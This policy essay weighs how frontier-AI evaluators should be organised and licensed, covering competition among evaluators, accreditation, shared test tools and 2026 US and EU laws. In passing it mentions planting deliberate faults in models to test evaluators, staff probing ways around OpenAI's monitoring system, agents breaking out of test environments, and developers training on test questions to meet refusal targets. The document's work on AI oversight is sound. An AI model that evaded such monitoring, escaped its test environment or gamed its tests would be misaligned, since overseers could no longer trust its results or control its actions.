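Hadfield and Clark expect the main benefit of competition to be new evaluation methods. They imagine seven private regulators that check facial-recognition systems for unequal treatment. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks a jury to judge individual cases. A government could license all seven, or only those whose methods it trusted. A single evaluator could use all three methods, but it would have less reason to invest in a method that might make its existing work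 obsolete. The experience of English legal regulators suggests that such investment depends on a real risk of losing clients.

Competition could also increase capacity. Much of the expertise is inside AI companies, and Clark and Hadfield hope some of the experts would leave to start evaluation businesses. They suggest OpenAI's safety and policy team could become one. In the short run, though, several new evaluators might spend much of their money bidding for the same few people. An evaluator spun out of a developer would also start with the kind of social ties that METR's critics object to.

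In the early forum exchange where one commenter opposed a monopoly, another feared that competition would let easier tests crowd out strict ones. Developers would adopt a consulting firm's easier standards because the firm had experience in other industries, and then say they had no time for stricter ones. The second commenter put the chance of such an outcome at about 10%. Anthropic has since hired a consulting firm, Accenture, but it also gave METR access, so the easier option has not displaced METR there.

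The last claimed benefit is that no single failure could disable all oversight. This depends on how many evaluators examine each developer. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of being captured or incompetent, independently of the others. The table compares one evaluator examining all six developers with three evaluators examining two each.

| Arrangement | Chance that every developer lacks a sound evaluator | Chance that at least one does |
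|---|---:|---:|
| One evaluator for all six | 10% | 10% |
| Three evaluators, one per developer | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three evaluators, two per developer | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Competition greatly reduces the chance of total failure. But if each developer hires only one evaluator, as in Clark and Hadfield's model, the chance that some developer escapes proper scrutiny nearly triples. That trade-off may be acceptable for car accidents or loan decisions, where the damage is limited to one regulator's clients, but it is a poor one if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. Giving every developer two evaluators solves most of the problem, though it roughly doubles the number of evaluations and requires developers to admit a second team.

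Several competing evaluators would also give the government more information than a monopoly would. Regulators could compare their claims about what is technically feasible, and the evaluators would have a reason to report one another for cheating.

### Licensing on harms that have not happened

The design assumes that government can tell whether evaluators are achieving the outcomes it sets. For common harms, it often can. If self-driving cars under one private regulator have 100 accidents in a year and those under another have 150 over the same distance, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the government has good grounds to investigate the second regulator.

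Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge evaluators by whether their clients cause them. Suppose a good evaluator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careless evaluator's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the good evaluator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 86% chance, so a clean record does very little to distinguish them. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was no higher than 1%, the government would need about 300 years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen, withdrawing the evaluator's licence would come too late to prevent the harm.

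Supporters of licensing have partly recognised the problem. Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would have a group of experts decide what "high confidence" in an evaluator means and which evaluators inspire it. Ball would let lawmakers set numerical targets for private regulators once there were more data on actual harms. In both cases the first licences would depend on expert opinion of an evaluator's methods, which is very different from withdrawing licences when evaluators miss outcome targets.

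Asking evaluators to supply the missing measurements is also somewhat circular. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Hadfield writes that nobody can measure how fast AI is moving and that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs, and presents IVOs as part of the answer. Fathom likewise says that in many areas of testing "nobody yet knows" how to measure what matters. Licensed evaluators may well improve the science, but until they do, the government can't use it to decide who deserves a licence.

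LawAI objects that developers would choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money. But insurers need to know how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says those data are missing. One answer in the forum exchange similarly proposed that an evaluator that misses a problem should pay the developer a large sum. The writer recognized that this wouldn't help with human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the payment.

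Government could instead measure events more common than catastrophes. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. A record of agents breaking out of test environments, for instance, would grow much faster than a record of disasters. These records would help only if the small incidents had the same causes as the large ones. An evaluator that found more incidents could also look worse than one that missed them.

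According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese technical standard already sets numerical targets for generative models, which must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Compliance is easy to check, but the standard measures answers to a test, not harm in the world. A developer could meet the targets by training on similar questions.

A better way to judge evaluators, suggested in the forum exchange, is to send them models with deliberate faults mixed in among ordinary ones. Suppose the government plants faults in 20 models and requires evaluators to find at least 16. An evaluator that normally finds 90% of such faults would pass about 96% of the time, while one that finds 60% would pass only about 5% of the time. The government would learn more in a few months than in decades of waiting for catastrophes. It would also have to count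 false alarms, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by calling every model dangerous.

The writer pointed out several problems with testing evaluators on deliberately faulty models. Making these models costs money, though adding faults to a finished model may be cheaper than training a new one. Someone could release a dangerous model by accident or on purpose. Evaluators might recognise the real model, especially if they knew that a developer had just finished training it. Success with planted faults also wouldn't prove that an evaluator could find faults nobody had thought of.

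Even so, a test of this kind would give the government some evidence of quality before it issued a licence. A licence for catastrophic-risk work would then resemble OSHA's recognition of laboratories, which depends on competence, sound procedures and independence, and several evaluators could hold one. But the government would no longer be holding them to an observable outcome, so an evaluator could undercut its rivals by doing less thorough work in areas the entry test didn't cover.

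## The argument for one public layer beneath competing testers

Somebody has to write the entry test for evaluators, keep the faulty models used in it secret, and decide who has passed. If two offices each ran a test, a weak evaluator could apply to the easier one. A market with many evaluators therefore still needs a single authority over entry. Supporters of a shared public layer would keep one provider where duplication is wasteful or a single authority is necessary, and let evaluators compete everywhere else.

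### Dividing the work into layers

The table shows one way to do it.

| Layer | How many providers | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for what tests measure and how to report them | One agreed text, many contributors | A public standards body |
| Accreditation of evaluators | One per country | A public body that does no testing |
| Test tools | One common version that anyone may copy | A government institute or nonprofit |
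| Classified or hazardous tests | One or very few | A government institute with secure facilities |
| Running other tests | Several | Accredited evaluators |
| Judging the results | Several | Accredited evaluators, with government deciding how much risk is acceptable |

The reasons for having one provider differ from row to row. If two accreditors disagreed about an evaluator, everyone else would have to guess which was right. For hazardous tests, the reasons are cost and the danger of leaks. A common standard makes results easier to compare. The case is weakest for test tools, since rival software does little harm beyond the expense of writing it twice. Competition is probably most valuable in judging results, because two careful evaluators can read the same evidence differently.

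Other industries already divide auditing work between public and private bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, and distinguishes three tasks in each audit, which are developing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and government judges only the auditors.

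A standards layer works only if evaluators can read the standards. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Any evaluator that has seen the framework gets a head start over newcomers, who can't prepare for it without seeing it.

### Accreditation in the European Union

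An outside firm must check some products before they can be sold in the EU. Under *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national body to accredit these firms. A firm applies to the body in its own country, which checks whether the firm is competent to do a specific kind of testing and, if so, issues a certificate. The body then monitors the firm and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Accredited firms compete for manufacturers' business.

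The accreditation body may not compete with anyone. It has to operate on a not-for-profit basis, and it may not test products, sell advice or own shares in a testing firm. It also may not compete with accreditation bodies in other countries, so a testing firm that fails accreditation in France can appeal but can't simply apply in Belgium instead. Without that rule, testing firms could shop for a lenient accreditor, just as manufacturers might shop for a lenient testing firm.

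A firm can seek accreditation abroad if its own country has made no arrangements for accreditation, or if the national body doesn't cover the kind of testing the firm does. It can also do so if the national body has not passed peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies from other countries examine it and a European association publishes the outcome. A national body that fails its peer evaluation in some field therefore loses its monopoly there. Authorities across the EU must accept the certificates of a body that passes.

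These rules would suit AI evaluation fairly well. Few countries have enough AI evaluators to justify a specialised accreditor, and the regulation already lets a state rely on another state's accreditation body when running its own would not be economic. But accreditation only establishes that a firm is competent. The manufacturer can still choose among accredited firms, so some evaluator shopping remains possible.

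There is little evidence that a single accreditor works better than several. A European Commission report on the years 2013 to 2017, carried by EU Monitor, found that the system had added value for the single market and for international trade. But the Commission was reviewing its own policy and did not compare the system with competing accreditors. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that only the national body can accredit with public authority, according to *The EU Court of Justice*, a notice from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB. The ruling does not show that the law is a good one. European Accreditation's *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025) urged the Commission to keep one body per state and avoid introducing competition. European Accreditation is the association of the national bodies, so it was defending its own members' monopolies.

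### The domain-name registry

The internet's naming system is a closer comparison for a market that opened to competition after one company had built the infrastructure. A name ending in .com can have only one holder, so somebody has to keep a single list. Until 1999, Network Solutions kept the list of .com, .net and .org names and was also the only company selling them to the public, at $35 a year.

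The US government made Network Solutions open the sale of domain names to competitors. Network Solutions kept the database, called the registry, and gave rival sellers, called registrars, access through a shared system. ICANN, a new nonprofit, accredited the registrars, and the first rivals began selling names in June 1999. From 2000 each registrar, including Network Solutions' own, paid the registry $6 a year per name. Within a few years many registrars were selling names for less than $10, without anyone having needed to build a second database.

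VeriSign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and sold the registrar business in 2003, but it still runs the .com registry under a contract that normally renews. The wholesale fee had risen to $10.26 by September 2024, and in 2023 VeriSign kept about two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit. Competition among registrars reduced only the part of the price that registrars control. If a private company owned the only store of hazardous AI tests, it could charge every evaluator as VeriSign charges every registrar, and its control of the common layer would give it a privileged position even if evaluators competed.

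The EU's rules offer some protection against this. Accreditation bodies can't distribute profits or invest in the firms they accredit, and the Commission can end its agreement with the European association with reasonable notice and without giving a reason. A public owner of AI tests could work under similar terms.

Domain names are also easier to open to competition than evaluations. A name works equally well whichever registrar sells it, so a low price doesn't harm the buyer, but an evaluation may be cheap because the evaluator did less work.

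### Common tools and common methods

UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute, released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use or change free of charge. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the answers. Evaluators can change one part and keep the others, so two of them can run the same tasks with different scorers to find out whether the scoring explains a difference in their results. METR already had working software of its own, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect for its enlarged task suite in January 2026, which suggests that sharing saves real effort.

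Evaluators that use the same software also share its errors. Suppose a shared tool cuts off long answers and its scorer marks them wrong. Three evaluators using it would all underestimate the model, and their agreement would look like confirmation. If each had written its own software, one of them would probably have got a different score and looked for the reason.

Open code makes such faults easier to find, but only if someone checks it. When a result could decide whether a model is safe to release, a regulator could have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tasks with independently written software. Open code also protects against a bad owner, because others could copy Inspect and keep developing it if UK AISI neglected it. Nobody can copy an accreditor's legal authority, so accreditation needs stronger safeguards than software.

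Developers can use the same software and still test their models differently. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a May 2026 post, describes how developers reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Its author had earlier written OpenAI's account of the benchmark's flaws. According to the post, Anthropic used 489 of the tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while OpenAI used 477. Anthropic averaged the results of 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Google averaged 10 for Gemini 3. The choice of tasks alone could change a model's score. A model that solves 400 tasks scores 80% out of 500, but nearly 84% out of 477 if the 23 omitted tasks are all ones it would have failed.

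The post proposes a system modelled partly on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. A developer would give an outside evaluator a near-final model at least a week before release. The evaluator would run the benchmarks with a standard method and publish the results at launch. It could also report a second score using the developer's own tools if the developer wanted one. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding, but no company would sit on the board and the evaluator would not depend on any single funder.

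Carmakers at first attacked Euro NCAP, claiming its tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings sell cars. The post's author hopes that AI developers will respond to the same pressure, with large customers requiring an outside evaluation before they sign contracts. Customers seem more likely to require one for programming ability, which they want to buy, than for a model's potential to help build a biological weapon.

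The author would accept a single evaluator but would prefer separate ones for fields such as programming, biosecurity and cybersecurity. These specialists would not compete with one another. Euro NCAP itself is closer to the layered model, because it sets the procedure and the rating while laboratories in several countries run the crash tests. A week may also be too short for anything beyond benchmarks, since the METR and Redwood Research employees who looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring system needed three weeks.

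The US government has started to build a shared test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Secrecy protects the questions, but it also prevents rival evaluators from checking them without NIST's permission.

### Who should write which test

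Tests need different authors depending on what they measure. Thurnherr and colleagues, in their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe four ways to develop one:

- A government institute writes it alone. This protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up outside evaluators.
- The institute writes it with hired experts, who bring specialised knowledge but take time to coordinate.
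- The institute or an AI company pays outsiders to write it independently. They can experiment and repeat one another's work, but government has less control over quality.
- An AI company writes it. The company has the expertise and does the work cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest.

The memo mentions nine criteria for choosing between these approaches but numbers only eight. Four concern the danger: what expertise it requires, how secret the information is, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the test's author wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily a government could check that the finished test works.

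The government first identifies everyone who could write the test, given their skills, money, access and security clearances. It then picks from that group whoever would be fast and efficient while also being independent enough for the risk. A test author with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if outsiders could easily detect a bad test.

Writing a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so a government institute should do it. A study of whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biology needs specialists but no classified information. For such studies, the memo recommends that government pay several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to write tests that others can check. It recommends the same for cyberattack tests that examine only a model's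 answers.

On this reasoning, the exclusive layer is fairly small. The memo warns against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much biological testing can target harmless skills, such as solving problems with laboratory methods. It also warns that outside groups may stop experimenting with other tests if officials signal too confidently which ones they want. The memo's co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, which would all probably gain work from its recommendations, though that doesn't make its sorting wrong.

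One of its suggestions would extend the public layer to access. A government institute could negotiate with developers on behalf of outside evaluators, who would then depend less on contracts with the companies they examine. New evaluators could also get terms they couldn't negotiate alone. Developers would still have to agree, unless the law required them to grant access.

### Leaving the most sensitive tests to government

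Stein and colleagues go further and would have government carry out some evaluations as well as supply tests. They would involve it directly in safety-critical tests, especially "white-box" tests, which examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which fall between white-box tests and ordinary use. A private market under public oversight could provide reviews of a company's governance and security, as well as "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

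They base their argument on the industries they studied, where public bodies did more of the auditing when the potential harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to check and the information was sensitive. But the study does not measure whether the audits worked, so it doesn't prove that public inspectors make dangerous industries safer than private ones would.

AI's place in this pattern is also unclear. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors including these risks and market concentration. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. At the top of that range, AI would need government testers more than nuclear plants do. At the bottom, it would be closer to accounting, where private firms do most of the auditing.

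The practical objection to a public layer is the hiring it would require. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of staff. They scale the public workforce in other industries to a $25 billion AI industry, which gives 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these figures rough, and a twentyfold range supports little more than the conclusion that a few dozen people would be too few.

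A rough count of the work gives a lower figure of about 50 full-time staff, which is still more than METR employs. The paper assumes that gathering evidence on one threat could take up to a dozen people. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each model needs two weeks of testing for each of four threats. With a dozen people on each test, that comes to 2,304 person-weeks a year, not counting the time needed to write new tests or review private evaluators' reports.

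Governments recruit slowly, so Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts whom officials can call on under standing agreements. This would help when there is a lot of testing to do, but many of those experts would come from the same few organisations that developers already use. The need for public testers may also shrink. In several of the industries studied, public bodies learned enough from their access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over more of the work.

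Private evaluators don't want to wait that long. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, it may soon be hard for both governments and third-party evaluators to make or check rigorous claims about losing control of AI. Stein and colleagues leave some room for private evaluators to get that access, because they consider government-appointed outside experts suitable for the most critical work. If the government chose the team instead of the developer, private specialists could do white-box tests.

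### The American centre and political pressure

The United States already has a public body that does some of this testing. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model could do without them. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

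No private evaluator can easily match those arrangements, so the centre is the obvious holder of the classified layer. But the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The White House has also become more involved with the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to two White House officials whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had been asked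 to report informally to a White House office.

A government that wants its country's companies to win has a reason to prefer good news about their models, and outsiders can't check the centre's unpublished research for signs of interference. None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons. But competing private evaluators wouldn't remove the risk if they all needed the centre's approval or its tests.

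European accreditation suggests two safeguards. One is peer evaluation by foreign bodies, which don't answer to the same politicians. UK AISI and CAISSI could review how each other tests models and publish the reviews as far as secrecy allows. The other is a ban on accreditors doing the work they accredit. Stein and colleagues want government institutes to test critical models and also review private evaluators' work, but the EU would not let one body be both a tester and the accreditor of its rivals. If CAISSI also issued federal licences of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes, it could refuse one to an evaluator whose findings contradicted its own. A separate licensing office would remove that conflict of interest, though it and CAISSI might both still answer to the White House.

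Private evaluators can also serve as a backup for a public institute. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that such an institute could lose its budget and become a "single point of failure", so they want other evaluators to have several sources of funding. The backup would work only if those evaluators already had their own tests and access to models when the institute failed. That would justify some of the duplication a shared layer is meant to avoid.

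## How the laws and bills of 2026 decide who may evaluate

In 2026, nobody in the United States needed a licence to evaluate an AI model. That year, three states passed laws that will either subject evaluators to vetting or create work for them, and members of Congress proposed a federal licence.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), also known as SB 5, sets up a three-year pilot programme for independent verification organizations (IVOs) from July 2027. On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright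 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it waiting in committee in September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

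The table compares how evaluators get in under each scheme, including two European ones.

| Scheme | Who admits evaluators | Limit on number | Test of competence and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot (SB 5) | Department of Consumer Protection | Five | The applicant's methods, staff, governance and conflict-of-interest policies |
| California IVOs (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | None | Expertise in AI risk; no operational or management dependence on the client |
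| California register (AB 1405) | Government Operations Agency | None | No entry exam; competence and independence rules apply to each audit |
| Illinois audits (SB 315) | Nobody | None | Demonstrated competence in frontier AI safety; no financial interest in the developer |
| FRONTIER Act IVOs (bill) | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | None | An adequate plan; independence from the AI industry |
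| EU code of practice | Nobody | None | Expertise in the risk, testing skill and good security |
| European Commission evaluations | European Commission | None | Expertise; independence from every AI provider |

### Five places in Connecticut

Of the 2026 laws and bills, only Connecticut's caps the number of evaluators. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five applicants and signs an agreement with each. An applicant tells the department which risks it will check for, what level of each risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, government sets the outcome, such as the acceptable level of risk, but in Connecticut the evaluator proposes it and officials accept or reject it.

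How the department divides the five places may matter more than the cap. Five IVOs that all verified medical chatbots would compete with one another, but if they covered five different risks, each would be the only approved evaluator in its field. The act has no rule for choosing among more than five good applicants, so the department could pick the best five or the first five. It also sets no minimum, and the department, which has to run the pilot within its available budget, could end up with one IVO.

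The pilot ends on June 30, 2030, which limits the damage a bad choice could do. But the department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts. An IVO approved in early 2028 would have done less than a year of work by then.

### California's register and its IVOs

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out certain AI audits in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The rule covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor pays a fee and files information about itself, including the standards it follows and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to pass a test, and the agency that registers auditors must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

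Designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) is a higher status. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria and application requirements. It must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. Any number of auditors may qualify.

AB 1405 favours one profession, licensed accountants. It treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. An accounting firm can therefore enter the market with rules and procedures it already has, while METR would have to build its own. The large accounting firms were not the first to evaluate frontier models, so this advantage does not come from having been first.

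### Applying the independence tests

Under AB 1405, an auditor must turn down an audit if its ties to the client, financial or otherwise, could reasonably be expected to compromise its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might well count, and so might the friendships and marriages that METR's critics object to. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the client in what is being audited. That rule could have applied to the Anthropic employee who moved to METR, depending on their old job.

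However, these rules would not apply to most of METR's current work, because testing a model's abilities or reviewing a risk report is probably not an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The FRONTIER Act sets a broader test, under which an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, not just of the company that hires it. Accenture, which has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would find this difficult. METR would have to explain its free use of developers' models. The under secretary would write the detailed rules within 180 days of enactment. Because the field is small and most of its experts have worked with the leading developers, a strict independence rule could leave only one qualified applicant. A looser rule would admit more competitors but also more conflicts of interest.

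Illinois lets the developer decide whether its auditor qualifies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A fact sheet from the technology distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. No office checks in advance that the auditor meets these requirements, but the state attorney general, who alone enforces the law, could later dispute the developer's decision.

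The FRONTIER Act would require a similar annual audit of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The auditors wouldn't need a licence, but they would need experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. A new firm has no such experience, so this requirement slightly favours existing organisations.

### What an evaluation is worth

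An evaluator's official standing is valuable only if clients gain something by hiring it or break the law by not doing so.

| Scheme | Who selects and pays | What the result is worth | How an evaluator loses its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | Developer selects, if it takes part; the act is silent on fees | Evidence in some private lawsuits | The commissioner suspends or revokes approval |
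| California IVOs | Client, voluntarily, at market rates | Relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive | The agency suspends or ends the designation |
| California register | Client | No special legal weight | Removal after notice and a chance to correct the problem |
| Illinois audits | Developer, which must hire one | A report to the state and the public on compliance | No official standing to lose |
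| FRONTIER Act IVOs | Developer, which must hire one; rules on funding to follow | Reports to government, which can lead to an emergency order | The under secretary must revoke the licence on certain findings |
| EU code of practice | Developer, if it has signed | Helps show compliance with the AI Act | No official standing to lose |
| European Commission evaluations | Commission | Evidence for enforcement | The Commission stops appointing it |

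SB 813 originally offered developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version that gave them civil immunity for harm from a model that a designated private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the later changes. One version only presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to prove otherwise. Legislators then removed the presumption and gave the work to a new standards commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version from that summer in which IVOs were "super-auditors" who judged whether a product went well beyond the legal minimum. The final act dropped the commission too. LawAI's August essay counted SB 813, which Fathom had backed, as a failure, but the reduced version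 became law soon afterwards.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that someone audited the system under a standard the agency has identified, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The act doesn't limit this benefit to audits by IVOs, so an ordinary registered auditor who applied the same standard could apparently give its client the same help in court. An IVO's main advantage would then be its reputation. A newcomer could do useful audits without the designation, which makes the designation less of a barrier to entry.

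Connecticut is similarly cautious about the legal benefit of verification. A developer can use its verification by an IVO as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only for risks that the state approved that IVO to check. The developer can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required.

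Illinois creates demand by requiring the audit. The auditor must state whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Penalties under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the capacity for this work.

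The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed IVO only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety measures were good enough, which is harder than judging whether the developer followed its own rules. It would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

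The bill would also give a retained IVO a legal right to see unredacted records and talk to staff, a right METR has never had with a developer. It would give no access to rivals without a client.

The federal bill would give evaluators the kind of immunity from lawsuits that early versions of SB 813 offered to developers. A licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence. This immunity would help a small nonprofit compete, since one lawsuit could otherwise bankrupt it, but it would also remove one penalty for careless work.

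If Congress passed the bill, it would largely displace Illinois's rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause is meant to override. Connecticut's pilot and SB 813 would be more likely to survive because they don't require developers to hire anyone.

### Europe's two routes

European law splits the choice of evaluator between developers and the European Commission. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but lets them use their own staff. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models.

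The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception prevents one evaluator from gaining a monopoly when evaluators are scarce, but it could also tempt a developer to be too selective.

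Signatories agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including a version with few safeguards, and to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The code doesn't define "adequate", but it comes closer than any of the American schemes to requiring several evaluators for the same model. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require one evaluator for each job. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed "at least one", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

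The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The developer has no say in who evaluates its model. Neither the Act nor the code caps the number of experts or evaluators. However, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission might draw up a shortlist, and such a list could become an informal cap.

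### How evaluators lose their standing

Connecticut's commissioner has the most freedom and can revoke an IVO's approval if its methods are misleading, if a verified model caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault, or if its participation is no longer in the public interest. California's agency has to write its own procedures, which must cover conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

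The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after certain findings, including that the catastrophic risks of models the IVO verified are not under acceptable control. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have a good reason to report the problems it finds.

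An IVO could also lose its licence on a finding that new technology has made its methods obsolete. This would stop an evaluator from relying on its early work. An IVO with only one test suite could lose its licence quickly unless it kept writing harder tasks.

Revocation is a credible threat only if developers can hire another licensed IVO. If the under secretary revoked the only licence, every very large developer would still be required to retain an IVO but would be unable to, so the under secretary would probably tolerate a good deal before revoking it. The bill also lets the regulations provide for corrective action, which would be easier than revocation to use against a sole licensee.

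### Whether any scheme favours the first evaluator

None of these laws or bills names an evaluator, whereas OSHA's early rules named Underwriters Laboratories and the Medicare law named the Joint Commission. Connecticut's cap could help early applicants if the department fills its five places in the order it receives applications. But those applicants would lose their places when the pilot ends, unless legislators extend it and keep the same five.

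Illinois, California and the EU leave entry open, but early entrants may still have an advantage. California's agency has to consider standards that AI auditors have published, and it may consult existing IVOs when it revises its criteria, so the first IVOs could help write the criteria their competitors must meet. The agency's advisory working groups must also include engineers from competing AI companies, who will have their own preferences about which evaluators should test them.

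Illinois has no public list of approved auditors, so developers there will probably start with auditors they already know. California's register should make newcomers easier to find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that businesses would be more aware of their options under the California framework.

### The first licence under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act doesn't limit the number of licences, but it could give the first licensee a temporary monopoly. Under section 5(b), very large developers must retain a licensed IVO within one year of the under secretary first licensing one "with capacity to accept an engagement". A company that becomes very large later has 90 days from then, if that deadline is later.

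Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and the under secretary licensed evaluator A on January 1, 2028. Every company that was already very large would need an IVO by January 1, 2029. If evaluator B got a licence in June 2028, developers could choose between the two before the deadline. But if B didn't get one until May 1, 2029, A would be the only lawful choice for four months after the deadline. A developer that refused to hire A could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $120 million by the time B arrived. The bill doesn't limit an IVO's fees, so A could charge a great deal.

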